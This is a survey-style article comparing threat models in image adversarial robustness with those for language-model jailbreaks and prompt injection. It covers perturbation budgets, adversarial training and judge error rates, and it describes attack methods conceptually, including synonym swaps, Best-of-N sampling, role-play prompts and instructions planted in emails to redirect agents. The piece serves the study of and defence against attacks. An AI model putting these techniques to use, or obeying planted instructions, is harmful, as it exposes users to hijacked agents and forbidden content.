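# Formal threat models in adversarial robustness: what changed between image attacks and language attacks

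## What a formal threat model is, and the one image research settled on

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep giving correct outputs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. For about a decade, most research on it dealt with image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Much of the work has since moved to language models.

A claim that a defence is robust means little without a threat model, which states the goal, knowledge and capabilities the claim assumes the attacker has. Image research settled early on a threat model precise enough to fit in one formula, and researchers made most of their measurements under it. Research on language models has no agreed counterpart.

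### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The examples that drew attention to the subject look harmless. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the pixel values of a photograph by 0.007, too little for a person to see, and Google's image classifier GoogLeNet gave it a different label. On GoogLeNet's numerical scale, 0.007 is the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

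Tiny changes to an input can have a large effect on a classifier, mostly because they add up. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lower every value with a negative weight by the same amount, so that every change increases the sum. If the input has n values and the weights have average absolute value m, the sum increases by εmn. The effect grows with the number of values, although no value changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because the changes it makes to the sum largely cancel.

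Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them to behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. The same trick therefore works on them, using the gradient (how much each input value affects the network's error) instead of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

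Linearity may not fully explain adversarial examples. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still call their origins mysterious and propose a geometric account. They estimated how many independent directions are spanned by the set of all images that a standard network confidently labels as, for example, "cat". The set extends in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with 10 to 20 for natural photographs of one class. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every point in it, so every picture of a dog is close to an image that the network confidently labels "cat". Across 18 networks, robustness rose as the number of directions fell. This correlation fits the account but does not establish a cause.

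### Goal, capabilities, knowledge

By 2019, most published defences had failed soon after they appeared. In response, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences in which they made the threat model part of the defence.

Carlini and colleagues write that without a threat model, proposals are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable", where a falsifiable claim is one that some experiment could prove wrong. Suppose a team claims only that its classifier is "robust to adversarial examples". A critic swaps a photograph of a cat for a photograph of a dog, and the label changes. If such swaps count as adversarial examples, the claim was false before anyone tested it. If the team replies that it never had such swaps in mind, it can give the same reply to every later counterexample, and nothing can refute the claim.

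They divide the threat model into three parts.

The *goal* defines what counts as success. An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, a malware writer wants a detector to classify a malicious program as harmless, but gains nothing when the detector flags a harmless program.

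The attacker's *capabilities* are the actions the threat model allows. An attacker without limits could flip bits in the network's stored parameters or tamper with its training, and no defence against altered images would help. Most work therefore allows only small changes to a natural input x. Formally, an altered input x′ is allowed only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a chosen distance and ε is the perturbation budget.

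The attacker's *knowledge* ranges from white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model and its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Black-box access can be restricted further, for example by capping the number of queries. Carlini and colleagues assume by default that the attacker knows how the defence works.

A threat model also limits which attacks can refute a defence. If researchers claim that a defence withstands changes of at most 1.5 in Euclidean distance, an attack that needs a change outside that limit may be useful research, but it does not disprove their claim.

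All this applies even when no real attacker is expected. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. A deliberate search may find it, and if a determined search under stated rules finds nothing, that is also evidence that the system is unlikely to fail by accident.

### Eight levels out of 255

For images the usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm ("L-infinity"), which is the largest change to any single value. An attack that has to stay within such a distance is a norm-bounded attack. The standard measure of how badly a classifier f can do is its worst-case loss within the budget:

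$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a picture, y is its true label, and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's output moves away from the right answer. The maximum is the largest loss over all pictures within ε of the original, and the expectation averages that worst-case loss over the data. Because the measure is an average, it is weaker than a guarantee for every picture.

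The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, for a total of 3,072 values. The usual budget is 8/255, which means the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each by at most 8 in either direction, or about 3% of the scale.

This limit is much looser than it sounds. A value far enough from both ends of the scale has 17 permitted settings, so a single picture can have up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. In the linear example, 3,072 aligned nudges of this size move the sum as far as switching about 96 values of average weight from one end of the scale to the other. Random noise of the same size, given weights of similar magnitude, would typically move the sum only as far as switching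 fewer than two.

The budget must not let an attacker change each pixel value by more than half the scale. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker with a larger budget can turn any picture a uniform grey, so no classifier can recover the label. Within that limit, the threat model depends on the assumption that a change within the budget doesn't alter the true label. At 8/255 this is mostly true. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed attacked CIFAR-10 pictures to people in a small study and estimated that roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer fitted their original label. On those pictures, the benchmark counts an answer as wrong even though a human would give the same one.

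Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the fraction of test images that the classifier labels correctly and keeps labelling correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. The published figure is therefore an upper bound, as Salvatore and colleagues note, because a better attack can only lower it. Proofs give a lower bound on robustness in the form of a certified radius, a distance within which the classifier's decision cannot change.

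### Training against the worst case

The formula for measuring damage is also a recipe for reducing it. Mądry and colleagues put a minimisation in front of the maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker's inner problem is to find the change δ that raises the loss most, and the defender's outer problem is to find parameters θ that keep the loss low even under that change. Adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch of pictures, the training program starts from a random point inside the budget, computes the gradient, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. After several rounds, it adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and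 colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels each within a budget of 8.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on adversarial examples made in a single step, which cut its error from 89.4% to 17.9% on digits attacked the same way. But Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, a network can fit the narrow set of examples that one step produces and still have no resistance to an attack that takes several steps.

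If the loss in the formula stays small under the worst permitted change, no permitted attack works, including attacks nobody has invented. But this holds only if the inner search finds the worst change, and nothing guarantees that it does. Mądry and colleagues tested the search experimentally by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual test pictures. The losses it reached were tightly clustered, without extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack they ran. A network of the same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures.

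### What a shared budget made possible

Because researchers used the same dataset, distance and budget, they could compare results from different laboratories. They could also automate the attacks and rank models by robustness. The usual tool, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no manual tuning. RobustBench, a public ranking, runs AutoAttack on every model it lists. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, and records the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each model.

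In April 2026 the top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was a network by Bartoldson and colleagues that classified 93.68% of unaltered pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly. A network with no defence gets 94.78% of unaltered pictures right and 0.0% of attacked ones.

Two other entries show why common rules are useful. The defence by Mądry and colleagues still scores 44.04% despite years of stronger attacks, less than two points below the figure they published in 2017. MeanSparse, an add-on that its developers fitted to the top-ranked network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses AutoAttack figures and therefore treats MeanSparse as the most robust of the 98 models on this track. An attack adapted to the add-on lowers the score to 73.10%, which is less than the same network scores without it. Everyone could see that the apparent gain had vanished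 because both figures refer to the same budget.

One entry comes with a proof that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24%. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, only 0.4 percentage points above the proven minimum. The tradeoff is that it labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

Robustness without proof also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures, and papers seldom state by how much. Bunzel compared each robust model with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture and found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Compared with the best ordinary classifier, the average loss is about 12 points.

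The problem is also far from solved. Wang (2026) writes in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* that adversarial training "remains one of the most effective defense mechanisms", nearly a decade after Mądry and colleagues gave it its present form. Bartoldson and colleagues needed 300 million synthetic images to reach the top of the table. Extrapolating from many smaller training runs, they predict that even for images of 32 by 32 pixels, robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

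### The charge that these were toy games

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract toy games with no connection to a specific security concern. Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper had made the norm limit popular, was a co-author. The paper reconstructed the same unstated rules from well over fifty papers: the attacker receives a random picture from the data, may change it within a small norm, and wins if the model mislabels it. It then considered what real attackers may do and sorted the answers by how much freedom the attacker has.

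| Attacker's freedom | What the attacker may submit | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes no human can detect | Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling one |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Innocent-sounding audio that triggers a voice assistant |
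| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still has to work |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The norm-bounded model comes closest to the top row, the row without a convincing case, but fits poorly even there. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a human but, for most pictures, a large one in any of the usual norms. Pictures at equal distance from an original can look very different from it or almost the same.

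The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. High winds also knock signs over, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST version of the defence by Mądry and colleagues, which had resisted every attempt to break it within its stated budget. They dropped the budget and required only that the digit stay clearly readable. When they changed only background pixels, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, with a median of six tries and no information about the network. These results did not contradict the defence's claim, which covered only changes within the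 budget.

Their last objection concerns an attacker who submits unaltered pictures and waits for the model to make a mistake. Many defences increase the error rate on unaltered pictures, so they make this attack more likely to succeed. In the paper, Goodfellow partly disagrees, arguing that for security, the number of errors often matters less than how easily an attacker can find one and repeat it.

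Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, gave the standard reply the following year. They concede that the norm-bounded model is highly limited and does not match real threats well, and that robustness within a small norm does not imply robustness to anything more realistic. But they argue that small-norm robustness is still necessary, because a system that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. An attacker who may make any change that preserves the content may also make a tiny one.

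The logic is sound for attackers with equal knowledge. It is weaker for a spammer who has never seen the filter's parameters and cannot compute the tiny change, which is presumably why Carlini and colleagues wrote "almost certainly". Meeting a necessary condition can also do more harm than good if it lowers accuracy and the attackers in question never appear. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a calculation in which one defended model is worth using only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the top entry on RobustBench has a lower threshold. It loses 1.1 points on unaltered pictures and gains 73.71 on attacked ones compared with the undefended network, so it is more accurate overall once norm-bounded attacks make up about 1.5% of inputs. Compared with the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's data, which is 99.5% accurate, the threshold is about 7%, if one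 assumes that this classifier's accuracy also drops to zero under attack.

The criticism succeeds against the claim that this research was securing real systems, but it is much weaker against the method. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow and his co-authors meant the norm limit as a toy problem that was easy to score, hoping its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions seemed not to carry over. But Gilmer and colleagues also grant that quantifiable rules make follow-up research easier, and the 2017 result supports this because it has held up within its own budget.

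### Two attack problems for language models

Language models face two kinds of attack that a pixel budget can't describe. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets the model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, the user is the victim of a third party, who places instructions in content the model reads, such as an email, to redirect what it does for the user. The stakes are higher when the model is an agent, a language model connected to tools through which it reads data and takes actions, because a redirected agent can forward the user's emails as well as misreport what they say. We can ask what the attacker wants, may do and knows in both attacks, but the answers are far less settled than they were for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten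 and colleagues, 2025) compares the two fields. Image research had clear objectives, tractable limits on the input and, usually, full access to the model. In language model research, the paper reports that notions of harm were mixed up with the measurement of robustness, inputs had no limit, and researchers could often only query a proprietary model.

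## The attacker's goal: from a wrong label to a harmful answer

An attack on an image classifier f succeeds when f(x′) ≠ y, meaning that the classifier's label for the altered image x′ differs from the true label y. The dataset already includes y, so a program can score attacks automatically by comparing labels. In a jailbreak, the model replies in free text and there is no true label to compare the reply with, so someone has to read it and decide whether it gives the attacker the forbidden content.

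Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that "harmful" has no formal definition that can be used to decide whether an attack succeeded. Early jailbreak researchers searched the reply for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if they found none. Most researchers now use a second language model, called the judge, and count an answer as harmful if the judge labels it so.

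### The judge function

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, make the judge part of the definition of a jailbreak. (Their threat model also limits how unnatural the attacker's text may be.) Let 𝒯 be the set of tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes, and 𝒯* the set of all finite sequences of them. A language model is then a function M from 𝒯* to 𝒯*. The attacker starts with a request x_malicious that the model should refuse, and a procedure f rewrites it in m steps, keeping the intent. The judge J takes an answer and the original request and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The attacker has to find

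$$x_{\text{jailbreak}} = f^{m}(x_{\text{malicious}}, M) \quad \text{such that} \quad J\big(M(x_{\text{jailbreak}}),\, x_{\text{malicious}}\big) = 1$$

J does the job that the true label did for images, except that J is usually a model too, and makes mistakes.

Boreiko and colleagues point out that a perfect judge would be equivalent to a solution to the jailbreak problem. A developer who had one could run it on every answer and withhold any with J = 1, so no attack could meet the condition. As long as jailbreaks are an open problem, researchers therefore have to measure them with an imperfect judge.

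Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, show how much a defence depends on its definition of unsafe outputs. They split a defence into that definition and a mechanism that enforces it. To make the definition perfect, they declared an output unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". They then trained three small models to avoid the word. The models avoided it on at least 90% of ordinary prompts, but on at most 3.5% once an attacker had added optimised text to the prompt. A filter that searches the output for "purple" stops all of these attacks. With real harms, the developer's definition only approximates the true set of unsafe outputs, and an attacker can seek harmful outputs that the definition misses.

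The same gap can make a defence look perfect. If a developer filters outputs with the judge that a benchmark also uses for scoring, the measured attack success rate drops to zero, because the filter has already removed every answer the judge would count as harmful. Any harmful answer that the judge misclassifies passes the filter and is scored as harmless.

During an evaluation, the judge J receives the answer and the original request in plain words, but a filter in a deployed product receives only the attacker's disguised version of the request. A perfect judge therefore gives a perfect filter only if the filter can recover the original request, or if the answer alone is enough to show the harm.

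### Does harm depend on the question?

Correctness is an input-dependent property. The label "cat" is right for one picture and wrong for another, so nobody can check the output without looking at the input. "Never give instructions for building explosives" looks like an input-independent property, which anyone can check from the output alone. Kim and colleagues formalise this rule by assuming a fixed set D* of outputs that are unsafe whatever the prompt. The defender's goal is to keep the model's output M(x) outside D* for every prompt x.

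This difference in goals helps explain why image research needed a perturbation budget, which keeps the correct label fixed. If an answer is forbidden in every context, no such limit is needed, and any prompt can be an attack.

But input-independence fails in fairly ordinary cases. Rando and colleagues mention a user who asks the model to repeat harmful text the user supplied. The output belongs to D*, so the attack succeeds by definition, yet the user has learned nothing and the model has shown no new weakness. To exclude this case, a judge must compare the answer with the prompt, which makes the property input-dependent again. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, describes one such judge, JailbreakRadar, which requires an answer to contribute something substantial beyond repeating the prompt.

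Then there is the answer that complies and is useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 for simply translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, therefore grades usefulness:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

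Here "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two grades run from 0 to 1. A cheerful answer with no content scores close to zero. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a large audit of judges, instead rated whether the model complied, so malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful. Neither rule tests whether instructions would work, and Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise can't tell whether they would.

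The StrongREJECT formula can also miss harmful answers, because it gives a score of zero to any answer the judge marks as a refusal, however many facts the refusal reveals. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) told their labellers to ignore refusals and disclaimers and judge only the substance of the whole answer. A refusal that contains working detail can therefore count as a successful jailbreak in their test.

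Requests, as well as answers, can be hard to judge for harm. For one of their two test sets, Timm and colleagues wanted requests whose harm lies in the information itself. They left out questions such as how to get a gun in order to shoot into a crowd, because without the stated purpose the question is only about getting a gun. Even after this filtering, pairs of experts partly disagreed about how harmful some of the chemistry and explosives requests were.

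Other benchmarks have been built less carefully. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a set of 160 "harmful" prompts, one of which asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. They found that complying with one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The benchmark counts answers to such questions as safety failures.

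Schwinn and colleagues also discuss copyright. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Such a model will reproduce the text without any attack, so its score reflects a design choice as well as robustness.

### What an error rate does to a success rate

Chouldechova and colleagues keep two things apart that most papers merge: the true success criterion, s, and the judge J that stands in for it. Their threat model for jailbreaks consists of s, a probability distribution over harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. If p is the true success rate, the rate that a researcher should expect to measure is

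$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it labels as successes. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of real successes that it misses, or 1 − TPR.

Boreiko and colleagues measured these rates for six judges. Two of the researchers labelled 2,000 answers by hand without knowing which attack or model had produced each one, and counted an answer as a jailbreak only if it was both harmful and relevant to the request. The most accurate judge was the one that comes with HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. It had an accuracy of 0.92, a false positive rate of 0.04 and a false negative rate of 0.18.

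A judge with those figures can overstate how often attacks succeed against a strong defence. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the true rate is 5%. The judge correctly flags 41 of the 50 successes, but it also flags 4% of the 950 failures, or 38. The researcher counts 79 successes and reports 7.9%, although nearly half of the counted successes are false. The judge's accuracy on these 1,000 answers is 95.3%, higher than in the original test, because most of them are failures, which are easier for it to classify.

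The last two columns of this table repeat the calculation for all six judges.

| Judge | Accuracy | FPR | FNR | Measured rate if the true rate is 5% | False share of counted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 7.9% | 48% |
| Llama3-70B, instructions by Boreiko and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 14.2% | 67% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 11.9% | 64% |
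| LlamaGuard2-8B | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 13.9% | 69% |
| Llama3-70B, JailbreakBench instructions | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 5.8% | 50% |
| LlamaGuard-7B | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 10.0% | 76% |

Llama3-70B misses 42% of real jailbreaks with one set of instructions and 6% with another. Boreiko and colleagues attribute the improvement to a list of harm categories they added to the second set.

The direction of the error depends on the true attack success rate. With the HarmBench judge, the two kinds of error cancel at about 18%. Below that, the judge overstates attack success, and a flawless defence would still appear to fail 4% of the time. Above it, the judge understates attack success, and a true rate of 60% is measured as about 51%. The measured difference between a weak defence and a strong one is therefore smaller than the true difference.

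A researcher who knew TPR and FPR exactly could solve the equation for p and correct for the judge's errors. But the rates vary with the model under attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each. They cite an earlier study where this happened in practice, with judges often mistaking one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer but rarely making the same mistake with other models.

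### How judges do on the output of attacks

The evidence from 2026 suggests that a judge's error rate in one setting is a poor guide to its error rate in another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* contains the most pessimistic results. It covers five attack methods, four open models and 6,642 human labels. On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unaltered requests and 58% on those from a larger Gemma model.

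The same judge scored 92% in one study and 45% in another, and much of the difference probably comes from which answers people labelled. To save money, *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, and people agreed with the flag on 1,437 of them, or 22%. This filter removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge gets right. The result therefore shows that judges can hardly tell real successes from other answers that look like successes, and these answers determine the success rate. It doesn't show that judges are useless on ordinary output.

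Some attacks benefit more than others from a judge's errors. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a prompt, collects up to 10,000 answers and picks the one that a judge rates most harmful. If a judge with a false positive rate of 4% made its errors independently, it would have a 50% chance of flagging at least one of 17 harmless answers, and an 87% chance with 50 answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports one comparison in which Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correction for false positives. A vote among several judges doesn't solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

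Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, varied the judge and kept its instructions fixed. One attack on one model had a success rate of 6% with a small Qwen model as judge and 88% with a small Gemma model. Each judge also gave feedback to the attack while it ran, so some of the gap comes from real differences in the attacks. The gap is still large enough to make most published comparisons doubtful unless they use the same judge. The judges all had 8 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may agree more closely.

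Davis and colleagues propose asking whether the original request can be inferred from the answer, which is easier to judge than whether the answer is harmful. A model receives only the answer and reconstructs the request it would fulfil. A second query produces five decoys, which are similar to the original request but ask for something different. The attack counts as a success if the reconstruction matches the original request better than most of the decoys do. With this method, the three judges estimate the same attack's success rate at between 36% and 48%.

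The method measures whether one can recover the request from the answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the answer fulfils it. Let m be the largest share of real successes whose request one cannot recover, b the largest share of failures whose request one can, and r the rate of correct reconstruction. Davis and colleagues prove that the true success rate p satisfies

$$\frac{r-b}{1-b} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{r}{1-m}$$

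In their tests, b was about 0.01 or less for refusals, but m was around 0.4. With those values, a reconstruction rate of 30% would place the true rate anywhere between 29% and 50%. This interval is wide and depends on estimates of m and b that come from another language model. The method's advantage is that its errors lean in a known direction, since it misses jailbreaks but rarely reports false ones.

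Mu's comparison is more encouraging. Mu ran six common judging methods on two sets of human-labelled answers, using the same underlying model for the five methods that need one. The best, JADES, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and grades the answer on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the answers in the first set and 95.2% in the second. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, reached 85.5% on the second set, where a judge that always answered "failed" would have scored 78%. More than a third of the attacks JailbreakBench counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. The six methods ranked in broadly the same order on both sets, but one set comes from the team that built JADES, so that team's idea of success may have shaped the labels too.

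Timm and colleagues checked their evaluator on models from 2026. It combines scores for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details in the answer. On 600 hand-labelled answers, it matched the human label 89.0% of the time, with a false positive rate of 2.3% and a false negative rate of 23.6%. If it missed successes at that rate everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%. The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal only above 75%, so it probably undercounts universal jailbreaks.

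### The view that jailbreaks are easier to specify

Some researchers think language models have made the defender's goal simpler, a view that Rando and colleagues present before answering it. An image classifier must output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but never for a picture of a cat, so the defender cannot just ban the label. They argue that a language model, by contrast, never needs to produce instructions for building explosives, so the defender can forbid them in every context.

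Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless parts. To claim that a model never gives the instructions, one would first have to define what counts as giving them.

The purple experiment supports both sides. As the optimists would expect, a simple output filter could enforce the definition because it was exact. But it was exact only because it covered a single word, and training the models to avoid that word still failed under attack. The optimists' argument is strongest for a narrow body of technical knowledge with few legitimate uses. Timm and colleagues studied such a case, and their two labellers agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but their automated evaluator still missed nearly a quarter of the real jailbreaks. The argument is weak for hate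 speech, political persuasion or adult content, where context decides whether an answer is acceptable.

### Goals that a program can check

Researchers can often evaluate prompt injection without defining harm. The attacker typically wants the agent to do something specific, such as send an email to an outside address, and the record of tool calls shows whether it did. Success is about as clear as in a targeted attack on a classifier, and no judge is needed to assess it. Rando and colleagues cite AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents, as a place where researchers can measure success precisely. They add that extending such environments takes substantial resources, and that many studies of prompt injection rely on language-model judges anyway.

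Some injected goals leave no trace in the record. If an attacker wants the agent to give its user a slanted summary of a document, success is as hard to score as it is for any jailbreak. Even a sent email is evidence of an attack only if the user didn't ask for it, so judging it requires knowing the input, as it does in image classification. Testers can check this because they wrote both the user's task and the injected one, so they know which task included sending the email.

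## The limit on what the attacker may write

Most research on jailbreaks and prompt injection lets the attacker write anything, with no counterpart to the perturbation budget. Before chatbots, researchers who attacked text classifiers did limit changes to the text, but they found it hard to say when a change to a sentence is small.

### Synonyms, edit distance and similarity

A text classifier sorts passages into a few classes, for example film reviews into positive and negative. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an early attack on these classifiers that only needs to query the model. A genetic algorithm replaces words with synonyms, keeps the versions that come closest to fooling the classifier, and recombines them until one succeeds.

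An attacker can change a pixel imperceptibly, but a reader can see every change to a text, so attacks on text need a different kind of limit. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sorted these limits into four kinds. The altered text may have to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, share characters with the original, or look untampered with to a reader. An attack succeeds if it fools the model and meets every condition that applies, so a list of yes-or-no tests replaces the single inequality D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

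Edit distance is the limit most like a pixel budget. It is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. A program can compute it exactly, which later made it useful for proofs, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing four letters turns Shakespeare's "summer's day" into a "winter's day", while a badly misspelt version of the line can be many edits away and still be readable.

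To limit changes in meaning, attacks compared embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words or sentences. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. TextFooler, a widely used synonym attack, required a similarity of only 0.5 between a word and its replacement.

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning of the text, on a scale from 1 to 5, and set the threshold at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, and those of the 2018 genetic attack averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found that 38% of the changes introduced errors. When people saw a mixture of real and altered sentences, they told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

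"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" raised the required similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole sentences, based on surveys of people, and rejected any change that added a grammatical error. Attack success rates fell by more than 70 percentage points on every task.

| Task | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter |
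|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI (the same question, other texts) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

Most of the apparent weakness of these classifiers therefore came from a loose limit on what the attacker could write. The requirement that swapped words be similar mattered most. Removing it brought attack success rates back up to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check added less than two percentage points.

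The loose limits had also distorted comparisons between attacks. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack's, but that advantage came from accepting worse synonyms. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same limits, the genetic search had a slightly higher success rate, at 95.0% against 91.1% with TextFooler's limits and 12.0% against 10.6% with the stricter ones.

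*Elephant in the Room* (2020) reported similar results for a range of attacks. Most of them fooled the classifier, but the altered text was often unnatural and often no longer fitted its original label. The second fault is more serious, because a classifier that changes its answer may be right, for example when new wording turns a favourable review into a lukewarm one. Roughly a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures also stop fitting their original label, but with text this happened often enough to undermine the results.

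The stricter limits show that a usable limit on text is possible, at least for synonym swaps, but not that the classifiers were robust to language in general. A paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing most of the words, and Morris and colleagues left that case open.

### Why jailbreak research dropped the limit

The case for letting a jailbreaker write anything starts from the purpose of the image limit.

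1. The correct label depends on the picture.
2. The perturbation budget keeps that label fixed, so any other label is an error.
3. In a jailbreak, the forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the prompt.
4. A limit therefore has no correct answer to preserve. A prompt that obtains the forbidden answer is a success whether it differs from the original request by one letter or has no word in common with it, so no starting text is special and neither is any distance from one.

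The limit on changes to an image also represented the attacker's need to hide the attack. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone jailbreaking a model doesn't need to hide the attack, but a third party who plants text in someone else's data may face stricter constraints.

Rando and colleagues conclude that no meaningful bound on jailbreaks exists. They list successful attacks that use role-play, gibberish or extremely long inputs. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. This counts as an attack on a language model because the attacker only wants the harmful information and doesn't care whether the model still works well. It would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone can ruin a classifier by retraining it.

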